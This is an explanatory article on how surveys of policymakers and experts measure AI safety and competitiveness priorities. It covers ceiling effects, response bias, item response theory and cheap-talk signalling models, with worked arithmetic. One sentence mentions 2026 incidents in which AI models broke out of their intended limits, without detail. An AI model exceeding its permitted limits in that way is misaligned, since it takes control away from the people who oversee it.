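# Ceiling effects and cheap talk in surveys of policymakers' AI priorities

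## What surveys of policymakers on AI ask

An elite survey is a survey of people who make or directly shape policy, such as legislators, officials, military officers and senior advisers. In recent years pollsters, universities and think tanks have surveyed such people in several countries about artificial intelligence, mostly to learn how much AI worries them and what regulation they would support. Campaigners and trade bodies cite the answers as evidence of what governments are ready to do.

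Agreement with a survey statement is often weak evidence of what policymakers would support when it requires a tradeoff. Between April and July 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners, most of them current or former US officials. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 96 percent agreed that humans must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. On the balance between the speed of AI development and safety, 38 percent of the same group chose a balanced approach, 32 percent leaned toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. The questions' different subjects explain part of the contrast. But respondents could also agree with the first statement without giving anything up, while leaning either way on the second question meant accepting less speed or less safety. The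 96 percent figure is therefore very little help in predicting how this group would advise on a bill that slowed AI development.

### Whose priorities, and which ones

Researchers define "elite" differently. Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, note that many elite surveys on AI cover company managers, entrepreneurs and academics, but relatively few cover political elites. They knew of only one earlier study of US policymakers' opinions on AI, which surveyed 690 local officials about uses such as autonomous vehicles and surgery. Political elites are the relevant group here, though that category is also imprecise, since 13 percent of the national security sample had never worked for the US government.

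Policymakers' views matter because they write the bills and divide the money. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues add an argument from the political scientist Robert Jervis, who held in 1976 that many conflicts arise from how decision-makers perceive a situation, whatever the underlying facts. On that view, an official who overrates or underrates AI will act on the mistake. Hatz and colleagues give two further reasons. First, the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so states do much of the regulating, and local officials influence the states. Seattle's AI guidelines, for example, helped shape Washington state law. Second, some research suggests that on polarized issues the public tends to follow politicians of its own party, so voters may later adopt the views their politicians hold now.

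Two policy aims recur in these surveys, AI safety and AI competitiveness. AI safety means preventing serious harm from AI, including misuse and loss of human control. AI competitiveness means leading or keeping pace with rivals in developing and using AI. Most officials would say they want both, so their priorities show only when limited money, legislative time or political goodwill forces them to put one ahead of the other.

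Questionnaires seldom use "safety" and "competitiveness" in quite these senses. Hatz and colleagues asked whether regulation to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair" would benefit the country, which treats fairness as part of safety. The national security survey contrasted safety with speed, which is a rough proxy for competitiveness. For example, an official might want to stay ahead of a rival by restricting its access to advanced chips, without wanting domestic developers to move faster.

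### Six ways to put the question

Most questions in this field take one of six forms. The examples are invented.

- In a rating question, the respondent picks a point on a scale. "How important is it that the government prevents serious harm from AI, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely)?"
- In an agree/disagree question, the respondent reacts to a statement. "The government should require safety tests before companies release powerful AI models: strongly agree, agree, neither, disagree, strongly disagree."
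- A ranking question calls for an order. "Put these in order of priority for next year: AI safety testing, computing capacity for researchers, AI in public services, defense against cyberattacks."
- In a points allocation, the respondent divides a fixed total. "Divide 100 points among those same four programs according to how you would fund them."
- A forced choice offers alternatives that exclude one another. "Which would you support: mandatory safety tests that delay new models by six months, or immediate release with no tests?"
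- In a conjoint experiment, the respondent chooses between packages whose features vary at random. One imaginary bill might combine mandatory testing, a three-month delay and a cost of $200 million, and its competitor voluntary testing, no delay and a cost of $50 million. After many such pairs the researcher can estimate how much weight each feature carries.

Rating and agree/disagree items usually serve as stated-importance questions, in which respondents say that something matters, or how much, without giving anything up. A legislator can rate both safety and competitiveness 5. A ranking doesn't allow two first places, but it yields only an order, so a member who puts safety second may value it almost as much as the first item or barely at all. Asking respondents to divide points among the items shows how far apart they are. Points allocations and forced choices are both forced trade-off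 questions, in which choosing more of one good means accepting less of another. A conjoint experiment builds the trade-off into the packages it presents, so respondents never have to say outright that safety is worth less than speed.

Simple agree/disagree items can detect large shifts in opinion. Hatz and colleagues used five-point scales to survey 524 local officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023, and the share who agreed that government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 percent. The item could not measure what officials would have given up for regulation.

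The richer formats are also harder to use with policymakers, who are few and short of time. These formats take longer to answer, and a conjoint experiment needs a great many choices to produce stable estimates.

### Why policymakers are hard to survey

The British House of Commons has 650 seats, and commercial pollsters usually get answers from about 100 members. With 108 answers split evenly, the 95 percent margin of error is almost 9 points either way, even after correcting for the sample being a sixth of the House. Smaller legislatures take longer to survey. Savanta took about a month to interview 100 MPs for *Deliberative Democracy Polling* (2026), which was not about AI. It took between two and three months each to interview 40 members of the Scottish Parliament, 33 of the Northern Ireland Assembly and 27 of the Welsh Senedd.

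Slow fieldwork is a particular problem in surveys about AI because events can make the results outdated. The national security survey closed on July 15, 2026, shortly before the public learned of a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their intended limits. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the survey's lead author, said she was sure the incidents would have influenced the results.

Hatz and colleagues kept their questionnaire short by showing each official a random five of fifteen policy questions, but this left only about 170 answers to each question in each wave.

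Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations, offered $150 for a completed survey, and got 111 back, a response rate of 32 percent. They recruited through professional networks and asked participants to suggest others (snowball sampling), which they acknowledge may have drawn in people who already regard AI as an important issue. The people who did not reply could also change the results. If only 20 percent of those 239 people leaned toward safety, compared with 32 percent of those who answered, the share among everyone invited would be 24 percent. Nobody knows the true figure for those who did not reply, and a larger sample recruited in the same way would not reveal it. Hatz and colleagues had a better sampling method, because the nonprofit CivicPulse drew random samples of officials in counties, municipalities and townships of more than 1,000 people, but the officials who replied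 may still have differed from those who did not.

It can also be unclear whose opinion a survey response reflects. A busy legislator may pass the survey to an aide who knows the subject better and holds different views. Published results do not always distinguish legislators from staff. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, for instance, group members of Congress, their staff and congressional support agencies into a single category when they describe respondents' experience.

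Policymakers who answer surveys themselves may not have thought much about AI. In the survey by Hatz and colleagues, 57 percent of local officials thought it unlikely that their government would have to make decisions about AI in the next few years, and just over half did not feel informed enough to make them. When they answered questions about federal AI policy, most were giving opinions on choices they did not expect to face.

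Organizations that fund these surveys tend to care about the results. The Future of Life Institute, which funded the national security survey, also publishes a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would far surpass human abilities, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely. The Institute for Security and Technology states that its supporters do not determine its conclusions, and nothing in the published figures suggests otherwise. A sponsor is more likely to influence which questions are asked and which answers are publicized. The headline of the survey's press release, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), comes from one respondent's remark, although the most common answer on speed and safety was "balanced".

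### British MPs, 2023 to 2026

YouGov polled 108 MPs online between May 3 and May 31, 2023, for Appraise, a network of AI policy and advocacy professionals. Appraise's *MP survey 2023* (2023) reports that 44 percent felt optimistic about AI and 23 percent felt that they understood its implications for citizens and society. The other questions covered jobs, fairness, the pace of development, regulators' competence and MPs' comfort with particular uses. Carter's *What Do MPs Currently Trust AI to Do — And Not Do?* reports that 67 percent were uncomfortable with the spread of AI-generated content. These questions measure mood and confidence, and an MP who was uneasy about every use on the list could still vote against every restriction.

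The poll's sample is also small for comparing parties. UKTN's *Just 6% of MPs trust regulators to govern AI, survey finds* reports confidence in existing regulators among 7 percent of Conservative MPs and 6 percent of Labour MPs, and calls the opposition "even more sceptical". If the sample matched the make-up of the House, as Appraise states, it held somewhat under 60 Conservatives and a little over 30 Labour members, so the comparison is between about four people and two.

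In a newer and narrower poll, Savanta (2025) asked 107 MPs about AI and copyright between February 7 and March 13, 2025, and weighted the answers by party, region, length of service and marginality. The poll was commissioned by the Publishers Association, whose members stand to gain if AI companies must pay for the books they use in training. The government was consulting on that question until late February. According to Knowledgespeak's *MPs call for AI transparency and fair compensation for copyright content*, 92 percent of MPs wanted developers to disclose their training material and 86 percent backed fair compensation.

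A less prominent finding is that 45 percent thought compensation requirements might raise the cost of AI development and slow progress. Since 86 percent backed compensation, at least 31 percent of MPs (86 plus 45, minus 100) must have backed it while believing that it could slow AI progress. These members' priorities would be the most worth knowing, but the published results do not show how much delay they would have accepted, or whether they had considered it.

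Neither poll covered the prevention of catastrophic harm, but some British legislators have since taken a public position on it. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reports that more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter in September 2026 asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban proposed by the MP Alex Sobel, and that the government declined. Signing a letter differs as evidence from answering a pollster confidentially, because colleagues, whips and voters can see who signed.

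### Policy actors in France, Germany and Switzerland

Trein, Lemke and Varone (2026), in *Generalist and specialist roles of policy actors*, asked about the choice between one set of AI rules for all sectors and separate rules for each. The more than 190 respondents included individuals and organizations, from trade unions to public administrations, working on AI in banking, health, social welfare or the new field of AI policy.

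The three researchers expected generalists, who are active in several policy fields, to favor common rules, and specialists to favor rules of their own. They found evidence of this, which they describe as only indicative. The divide widened when respondents considered whether their own field should come under a common framework. Support for this was markedly lower in fields with many specialists, such as health. A respondent can approve of comprehensive AI regulation in general and still want an exemption for their own field, which a question about regulation in general would not reveal.

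### Why the public cannot stand in for politicians

A Canadian study shows why researchers can't make up for the scarcity of politicians by surveying the public, who are easy to reach in large numbers, and adjusting the results until the sample resembles politicians in age, education and other traits. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI among Politicians and the Public* reports parallel surveys of 1,100 local politicians and 5,510 of their constituents, which asked what respondents thought AI would do to firms, consumers and workers. The researchers then applied latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups by the pattern of their answers across many questions.

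Politicians most often saw technology as complementing workers and favored long-term policy responses. Citizens were more likely to expect it to replace workers and preferred protection against short-term harm. These gaps remained after the researchers adjusted for key differences in the makeup of the two groups.

In a hypothetical example of that adjustment, 60 percent of politicians and 40 percent of citizens expect AI to complement workers, and the figure is 45 percent among citizens with the same age and education profile as the politicians. Differences in age and education then explain 5 of the 20 points, and something else explains the other 15. People who run for office may already think differently, or the job may change their views through briefings and responsibility for the local economy. Reweighting a public sample cannot reproduce either effect.

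A fixed correction would not solve the problem either, because the gap between politicians and the public varies from place to place. Politicians in communities with high exposure to earlier automation were more skeptical of technology's economic benefits. The study concerned economic effects in Canadian local politics, so it does not show how much politicians and the public differ on AI safety, but it gives good reason not to assume that they agree.

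## Ceiling effects: why near-unanimous answers tell little

A survey question has a ceiling effect when many answers fall at the top of its scale, so researchers cannot use it to tell those respondents apart. Health researchers routinely check for this, because a questionnaire on which most patients get full marks doesn't help them decide who needs treatment. *A Thai version of the Michigan hand questionnaire (Thai MHQ)*, which reports a test of a translated questionnaire for hand patients on 217 people, applies the common rule of thumb that a ceiling effect exists if more than 15 percent of respondents get the highest possible score. When that happens, the scale probably lacks items that are hard enough, and researchers can't measure improvement in patients who already have full marks.

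This problem also arises when pollsters ask policymakers the same question every year. If 95 percent of a parliament call AI safety important in 2025 and the members then become far more worried, the 2026 figure can rise by at most five percentage points.

The 15 percent rule suits total scores added up from many items, but it is too strict for a single question with a few answer options. People answering a five-point question at random would choose the top option 20 percent of the time.

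A high figure can also reflect real agreement. For example, 95 of the 100 members in each of two parliaments might agree that the government should prevent serious harm from AI. If a pollster then asked whether they would support mandatory safety tests that delayed new models by six months, 92 might say yes in the first parliament and 50 in the second. The original question would have measured a consensus in the first parliament and hit a ceiling in the second, but nobody could have told which was which from the 95 percent figures alone. Even the first parliament might split over a delay of five years, so a claim of consensus should state the most demanding question on which respondents still agreed.

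### The arithmetic of 95 percent

If each yes counts as 1 and each no as 0, and a share p of respondents say yes, the average answer is p. The variance, which measures how far answers spread around the average, is their average squared distance from it. Each yes lies 1 − p from the average and each no lies p from it, so the variance is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). When 50 percent say yes, the variance is 0.25, the highest possible. When 95 percent say yes, it is 0.0475, less than a fifth of that.

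Near-unanimous answers vary too little to track variation in anything else. Suppose that 95 of 100 legislators call AI safety important, and that 50 of the 100 later vote for a binding safety rule. The answers would match the votes best if all 50 yes votes came from the 95, but even then 45 of the legislators who called AI safety important would not have voted for the rule.

| | Voted for the rule | Voted against | Total |
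|---|---|---|---|
| Called safety important | 50 | 45 | 95 |
| Did not | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Someone who knew only that the vote would split evenly would give each of the 100 members a 50 percent chance of voting yes. Among the 95 who called safety important, the chance is 50 out of 95, or 52.6 percent. The best prediction from the survey is a yes from each of those 95 and a no from the other five. It would get 55 votes right, compared with about 50 by guessing.

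The correlation between answers and votes has a cap for the same reason. It depends on how many people gave both a yes answer and a yes vote, compared with how many would have done so if the two were unrelated. Here the unrelated case gives 95 percent of 50, or 47.5 people. The true number cannot exceed 50, so the excess is at most 2.5 people in 100, or 0.025. Dividing by the two standard deviations (the square roots of 0.0475 and 0.25, which multiply to about 0.109) gives a correlation of about 0.23, where 1 would mean that the answers predicted every vote. *Temperature Anomalies and Climate Physical Risk in Portfolio Construction* (2026), a finance paper, contains a proof of the general formula. For any two yes/no variables with shares p and v, the highest possible correlation is

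(min(p, v) − pv) / √( p(1 − p) × v(1 − v) ).

This arguably makes the correlation a poor tool for yes/no data. *Measuring Dependence between Events* (2024) proves that the coefficient can range from −1 to 1 only if both shares are 50 percent, and concludes that it is not a particularly useful measure for such variables. An analyst could divide the coefficient by the maximum possible for the given shares. The table above would then count as a perfect association, because nobody who declined to call safety important voted for the rule. But 45 members called safety important and voted no, and a campaigner counting votes needs to know about them.

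The favorable case is also fragile, because a couple of members ticking the wrong box could nearly eliminate the correlation. If two of the five dissenters had voted for the rule, the share of yes votes among the 95 would be 50.5 percent and the correlation about 0.05. If three had, the correlation would be slightly negative.

Information theory offers a second way to measure the loss. If a share p of respondents say yes, the average information in an answer, in bits, is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which measures how uncertain one was before hearing it. An answer carries 1 bit on average when respondents split evenly and 0.29 bits when 95 percent agree. In the table above, the answers remove only about 0.05 bits of the 1 bit of uncertainty about how a member will vote, mostly because the five people who did not call safety important all voted no.

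The next table gives the same quantities for other levels of agreement, assuming an evenly split vote and the case most favorable to the survey.

| Share agreeing | Variance | Information (bits) | Highest correlation with the vote | Highest share of yes votes among those agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| 65% | 0.23 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 77% |
| 80% | 0.16 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 63% |
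| 95% | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 53% |
| 98% | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 51% |

In a Savanta survey, 92 percent of British MPs said that AI developers should disclose their training material. MPs' answers to that question could correlate with an evenly split vote at no more than 0.29. The limit is higher when the vote is also lopsided. If 90 of the 100 legislators voted for the rule, the correlation could reach 0.69, but predicting that every member would vote yes would already be right for 90 of them.

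### Easy questions and hard ones

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, explains which people an easy question can distinguish. It places respondents and questions on one scale. For a survey on AI, a respondent's position (θ) would be how strongly they want action on safety, and a question's difficulty (b) would be how strongly someone must want action to have a 50% chance of agreeing. In the simplest version, the chance of agreeing is 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b))).

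An easy item, such as "AI safety is important", might have a difficulty of −3. A moderate legislator at 0 would agree with a probability of 95 percent and a strong supporter at 2 with a probability of 99 percent, so their answers would nearly always be the same. On a harder item with a difficulty of 1, such as support for a costly binding rule, the probabilities are 27 and 73 percent. In this model, the information an item gives about a person is P(1 − P), where P is that person's chance of agreeing. It is highest, at 0.25, when the person's position matches the item's difficulty. For the moderate answering the easy item, it is about 0.045.

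The easy item distinguishes between legislators at the other end of the scale, such as one at −4 (27 percent) and one at −2 (73 percent). That could help identify the few outright opponents of any action on AI safety, but it does not help distinguish among the members in the middle, who usually decide a close vote.

The model assumes that a single trait drives all the answers. But concern about AI and willingness to accept tradeoffs could be separate traits, and a legislator could be very concerned yet have little willingness to accept tradeoffs. A harder item would then partly measure a different trait.

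### Why answers crowd at the top

One cause of near-unanimous answers is the subject of the question. In *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, Stokes (1963) argued that a popular model by the economist Anthony Downs fitted the evidence very poorly. The model places voters and parties on a scale of how much the government should intervene. Stokes distinguished position issues, on which people want different things, from valence issues, on which almost everyone wants the same outcome and disagreement is about priority, cost or means. On valence issues, voters judge parties by which of them they associate with the good outcome, such as prosperity or honest government.

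AI safety, in the sense of preventing serious harm, is almost a valence issue by definition, since hardly any legislator favors serious harm. AI competitiveness is also a valence issue, while requiring a license to train a large AI model is a position issue. Respondents who give near-unanimous answers to a valence question are answering sincerely.

General wording can also produce near-unanimous agreement on issues that divide people. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, interviewed a random 1 percent of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Between 94.7 and 98.0 percent agreed with each of five general principles, such as that the minority should be free to criticize majority decisions. They were also asked about ten specific applications, such as whether a Communist should be allowed to make a speech in the city or whether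 only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on tax-funded projects. Agreement did not reach 90 percent on any of the ten, and on about half of them the majority took the side that contradicted the principles.

Education helped only somewhat, which is relevant to surveys of officials. Highly educated voters in Ann Arbor reached 90 percent agreement on three of the ten applications, while those in Tallahassee did so on none. About three-quarters of the highly educated voters in Ann Arbor wanted to restrict the tax referendum to taxpayers.

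These voters were not necessarily confused. Prothro and Grigg inferred that people who would deny a Communist a platform were reacting to Communism and did not oppose free speech in general. A legislator who supports AI safety but opposes a particular testing bill may likewise be reacting to the agency that would run the tests, or to the bill's sponsor. A specific question is closer to the actual decision, but its answer can have more than one explanation and doesn't always predict conduct. In Tallahassee, 42 percent said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor, yet a Black candidate had campaigned there a few months earlier and white residents had not tried to stop the campaign.

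Some respondents also tend to agree with any statement, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence. It can be hard to rule out, as in Prothro and Grigg's survey, where agreeing was the democratic answer on all five general principles but disagreeing was the democratic answer on six of the ten applications. Part of the drop between the two sets may therefore come from people who agreed with everything. Acquiescence cannot explain the whole drop, because agreement also fell short of 90 percent on the four applications where agreeing was the democratic answer.

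Acquiescence is one form of satisficing, which means giving a good enough answer instead of working out the best one. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick applied the term, coined by the economist Herbert Simon, to surveys. He argued that people satisfice more when a question is hard and when they have less ability or motivation to answer it. Legislators have the ability, but many are short of time and have thought little about AI.

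Another form of satisficing is to give every item in a list the same rating. A member who scores safety, competitiveness, privacy and jobs 5 out of 5 finishes quickly, which is one reason researchers sometimes ask for rankings instead. *Ceiling Effects in Satisfaction-Based Survey Items* reports a possible example among Indonesian trainee science teachers, who rated 22 items on lectures, teaching materials and practical classes. The average for each of the three subjects was 3.5, with about half of the answers at the maximum. For lectures, the average was 3.503, the standard deviation was 0.500, and 50.3 percent of answers were at the top. A four-point scale gives exactly these figures when about half of the answers are 4 and the rest are 3, so the lower two points went unused.

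The same trainees gave widely varying ratings of their own motivation, so they were able to use the full scale. But averages can't show whether individual trainees repeated one rating throughout, and the three parts of the course may have been equally good.

The last cause is who chooses to respond. As in the national security survey, people who care about a subject may be more likely to take part. Suppose a researcher invites 100 officials, of whom 80 think AI safety is important and 20 do not. If 60 percent of the first group and 15 percent of the second reply, the researcher receives 48 answers from the first and 3 from the second, and reports 94 percent agreement with a respectable response rate of 51 percent.

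### Fifty practices for AGI labs, 2023

Several of these causes probably affected a well-known expert survey, *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler et al., 2023). In April and May 2023, shortly after the release of GPT-4, Schuett and colleagues asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. They defined AGI as AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. They received replies from 51 of the 92 people they invited from these companies, academia and civil society. Respondents rated up to 50 statements of the form "AGI labs should...", from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

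A majority agreed with 49 of the 50 practices. On average, 85.2 percent agreed with each practice and 4.6 percent disagreed. Seven practices drew 98 percent agreement, including pre-release risk assessments, evaluations for dangerous capabilities, third-party audits, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. The practice with the most opposition was avoiding the release of models far more capable than any existing one, which 16.2 percent opposed.

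Schuett and colleagues suspected that the abstract framing of their statements had raised agreement. The statements did not specify how or when a company should do each thing, so one respondent may have read "should" as "now" and another as "when AGI is near". The researchers called the high agreement "a feature, not a bug", because they wanted to find ideas with enough support for others to work out in detail. The survey served that purpose, but it is much less useful to advocates who want to know which experts would support a given regulation.

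All 50 statements were worded in the same direction, so a tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content could have raised every figure. Each person gave about 45 ratings, and the median respondent took 11 minutes, which allows roughly 15 seconds per rating. That is enough time for someone who has already considered an idea to rate it, but not much time to weigh its drawbacks.

The choice of respondents also mattered. The researchers selected people with a track record in AGI safety and governance. They acknowledged that they had probably favored experts they knew, and that the more interested experts may have been more likely to reply. On one item, 50 of the 51 respondents (98 percent) agreed. Depending on how the 41 who did not reply would have answered, agreement among all 92 could be anywhere from 54 to 99 percent. The figure is probably well toward the upper end, given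 how the researchers chose the experts.

A ceiling hides differences between people more than differences between practices. Average scores ran from 1.9 for risk assessment before release down to 0.4 for notifying other labs of a release, so the survey gave a usable ranking of the practices but only weak evidence of who would resist which one. Respondents from companies agreed more overall, with an average of 1.54 against 1.36 in civil society and 1.16 in academia. But they were less supportive than the others of pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear (1.4 against 1.9) and of notifying a government before release (0.5, against 1.5 in academia and 1.0 in civil society). Neither difference was statistically significant in groups of 25 and 13 people. Still, both practices would directly restrict a company's decisions, so it would be natural for its employees to hesitate over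 them.

Agreement was also a poor guide to what the companies were doing at the time. Using public information, Schuett and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all practiced red teaming. Third-party audits had equally broad support, but only OpenAI had announced plans for them. The statements that a lab should have a board risk committee, a chief risk officer and an internal audit team averaged between 1.3 and 1.4, but none of the three companies seemed to have any of these.

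Much of what followed the survey concerned dangerous-capability evaluations, which the companies had already begun when the experts answered. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Each set out how the company would test for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards the results would trigger. Schuett and colleagues had noted that it remained unclear what labs should do if they found such a capability, and the companies wrote the first answers themselves.

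### General and specific support among local US officials

The survey of local officials by Hatz and colleagues included one general statement, that the government should regulate AI, and fifteen specific policies. Between 2022 and 2023, agreement with the general statement rose from 43 to 68 percent among Republicans and from 75 to 84 percent among Democrats, so the gap between the parties narrowed from 32 points to 16.

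Some of that narrowing is a ceiling effect, because Democrats had only 25 points left to gain and Republicans had 57. Odds are less sensitive to this. The odds that a Democrat agreed were 4 times the odds that a Republican agreed in 2022 (3 to 1 versus about 0.75 to 1) and about 2.5 times in 2023 (5.25 to 1 versus 2.1 to 1). The parties did converge, but by less than the percentages suggest.

Officials rated whether each specific policy would benefit the country between 2025 and 2050. The next table shows the share who agreed, with both waves combined, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans. Hatz and colleagues reported a regression coefficient for each step from Democrat to independent to Republican, so the gaps in the table are double their coefficients. The gaps are 2022 estimates, in points on a five-point scale, adjusted for age, education and location.

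| Statement or policy | Agreed | Democrats' lead over Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter data privacy rules | 80% | 0.37 |
| Retraining for workers at risk from automation | 76% | 0.56 |
| Rules ensuring AI systems are safe, robust and fair | 72% | 0.61 |
| *Government should regulate AI (general statement)* | 64% | 0.73 |
| Stronger antitrust policy | 58% | 0.72 |
| Stricter requirements for AI in court decisions | 55% | 0.79 |
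| Audits for bias in hiring systems | 52% | 0.77 |
| Universal basic income | 24% | 1.72 |

Three specific policies drew more support than the general statement, the reverse of what Prothro and Grigg found. The wording may explain this, since a conservative official who disliked the phrase "regulated by the government" could still want data privacy. A specific item is therefore not always harder to agree with than a general one if it names a benefit and leaves out the cost. None of these items mentioned what a policy would cost or who would pay.

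Democrats' and Republicans' answers are closer together on policies with higher support. A ceiling would produce this pattern, since two groups that both score near the top have little room to differ. But the parties may also simply agree more about privacy than about antitrust. Partisanship varies by subject regardless of ceiling effects. More officials opposed than supported a ban on police use of facial recognition, yet the estimated gap between the parties was only 0.26 points, too small to distinguish from zero.

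Support for the general statement rose by 18 percentage points, from 56 to 74 percent, but Hatz and colleagues found no statistically significant change on any specific policy. Their estimates imply that the average Democrat moved up by 0.37 points on the general statement and the average Republican by 0.66. On an index averaging all the policy questions, including the general one, the rises were 0.11 and 0.22, and the margin of error for the Democrats' figure included zero. Only about 170 officials in each wave rated any one policy, so the survey could have missed modest increases, but there was no similar jump in support for specific policies.

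The local officials' answers also provide some evidence against heavy acquiescence. The officials rated their five policies together in a grid, which makes it easy to tick the same column all the way down. Yet 58 percent disagreed that a universal basic income would be beneficial, including 45 percent who disagreed strongly.

### Harder items, longer scales and their limits

The standard fix for a ceiling effect is to add harder questions. Suppose that, of 100 legislators surveyed, 95 support mandatory safety tests for new AI models, 70 still support them with a three-month delay, 40 with six months and 15 with a year. If everyone who accepts a longer delay also accepts the shorter ones, the four questions divide the legislators into groups of 5, 25, 30, 25 and 15. Knowing a legislator's group gives about 2.1 bits of information, compared with 0.29 for the first question alone. A researcher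 can also see at which delay each legislator stops supporting the tests.

In practice some members will accept six months and reject three, through carelessness or because they understood the questions differently. The items are also harder in only one respect, so a member who rejects the six-month version may still care a great deal about safety but think that a delay would hand the lead to foreign companies, or doubt that the tests work. Harder items are a further problem in surveys of politicians because the samples are usually small. With 100 respondents, 15 percent is only 15 people, too few to compare by party.

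A longer scale is easier to add. Replacing a five-point scale with one from 0 to 10 lets people who would all have chosen 5 choose among 8, 9 and 10. This helps only if those numbers mean the same thing to different people. Some respondents avoid the ends of any scale, so a legislator who answers 8 may be as committed as a colleague who answers 10. On a valence issue, everyone may choose 10. The Indonesian trainees left half of a four-point scale unused, and more points at the top would have helped only if they had finer distinctions to report.

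Researchers can counter acquiescence by reversing half of the statements so that agreement sometimes means opposition. This works for position issues, but nearly everyone will reject the reverse of a valence statement, such as "Preventing serious harm from AI is unimportant", so answers cluster at the bottom of the scale instead of the top. A better approach is to offer two defensible statements and ask which comes closer to the respondent's view.

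Statistical adjustment cannot recover differences that the survey did not record. Some models treat a top score as "at least this much" and estimate how far above the maximum people would have gone. These estimates assume a shape for the distribution of opinion, often a bell curve, and when 95 percent of the answers are identical, they depend almost entirely on that assumption.

All these fixes still rely on questionnaire answers. A legislator can accept a hypothetical six-month delay as easily as they can call safety important, because the answer won't delay any model and no company in the constituency will complain.

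## Cheap talk: what a costless statement can reveal

Survey answers, like most speeches and summit declarations, cost almost nothing to give. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, which *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener want similar things.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and an employer with one demanding job and one easy job. If Sally would be bored in the easy job with high ability and stressed in the demanding job with low ability, she has no reason to lie, and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her work, she will claim high ability whatever the truth, and the employer learns nothing from her claim. Sobel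 (2007), in *Signaling Games*, states the general rule that cheap talk cannot help a listener tell possible speakers apart when they all prefer the same response. An official who wants every campaign group to see them as a friend of AI safety, whatever their real view, is in the same position as Sally when the demanding job pays better.

### The Crawford-Sobel model

Many officials would probably like to seem a little more concerned about AI than they are, but not much more, because a group that took them for champions of the issue would ask them to sponsor bills. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) models this kind of partial conflict of interest.

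Let θ be an official's true concern about AI risk, from 0 (none) to 1 (the highest possible). The official knows θ, while a campaign group knows only that every value is equally likely. The official sends a message, and the group then picks a number a, which is how far it will treat the official as a champion. The group wants a to equal θ, and its loss is (a − θ)². The official wants a to equal θ + b, and their loss is (a − θ − b)². Both sides know the bias b, which is the gap between their aims.

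Suppose b is 0.1 and the group believes any number it hears. An official at 0.3 would claim 0.4. The group knows the bias and would learn to subtract 0.1, so the official would claim 0.5, and so on. Precise claims therefore cannot stay credible, but vague ones can, because the official cannot exaggerate them by a small amount. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium, meaning a situation in which neither side could do better by changing its own behavior, the range from 0 to 1 splits into intervals and the official reveals only which interval θ is in.

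Two conditions determine the intervals. First, when the group learns which interval contains θ, its best action is the midpoint of that interval. Second, an official exactly on the boundary between two intervals must be indifferent between the two messages, or officials just beside the boundary would switch. With two messages and a boundary at t, the midpoints are t/2 and (1 + t)/2. The boundary official wants the group to act at t + b and is indifferent only if that point is halfway between the midpoints, so t + b = (1 + 2t)/4, which gives t = 1/2 − 2b.

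When b is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3. Officials below it report low concern and the group acts at 0.15, while officials above it report substantial concern and the group acts at 0.65. An official at 0.2 would like the group to act at 0.3, but the only exaggeration available would lead it to act at 0.65, which is further from 0.3 than 0.15 is, so the official tells the truth.

With more messages, the boundary condition makes each interval 4b longer than the one below it, as Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, set out. If the first of N intervals has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since ℓ has to be positive, N messages are possible only if

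2N(N − 1)b < 1.

At b = 0.1, three messages would make the left side 1.2, so two is the maximum. At b = 0.25, two messages make it exactly 1, which is too high, so the messages convey no information. The next table shows the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The last column gives the reduction in the group's average squared error, compared with having no message.

| Bias b | Distinct messages | Officials sending the top message | Error removed |
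|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 26% | 96% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 49% | 84% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 65% | 68% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 70% | 63% |
| 0.20 | 2 | 90% | 27% |
| 0.225 | 2 | 95% | 14% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 100% | 0% |

Exaggeration can thus produce nearly unanimous answers even when officials differ widely. At a bias of 0.225, 95 percent of officials send the top message, and the group acts at 0.525, barely above the 0.5 it would have chosen without a message. The 5 percent who send the low message reveal much more, because the group can place them between 0 and 0.05.

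There is also always an equilibrium in which the group ignores everything the official says, so the official has no reason to say anything informative. Farrell and Rabin find this absurd when speaker and listener share a language and have no conflict of interest. They argue that people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course, adds that with these losses both sides prefer the more informative equilibria.

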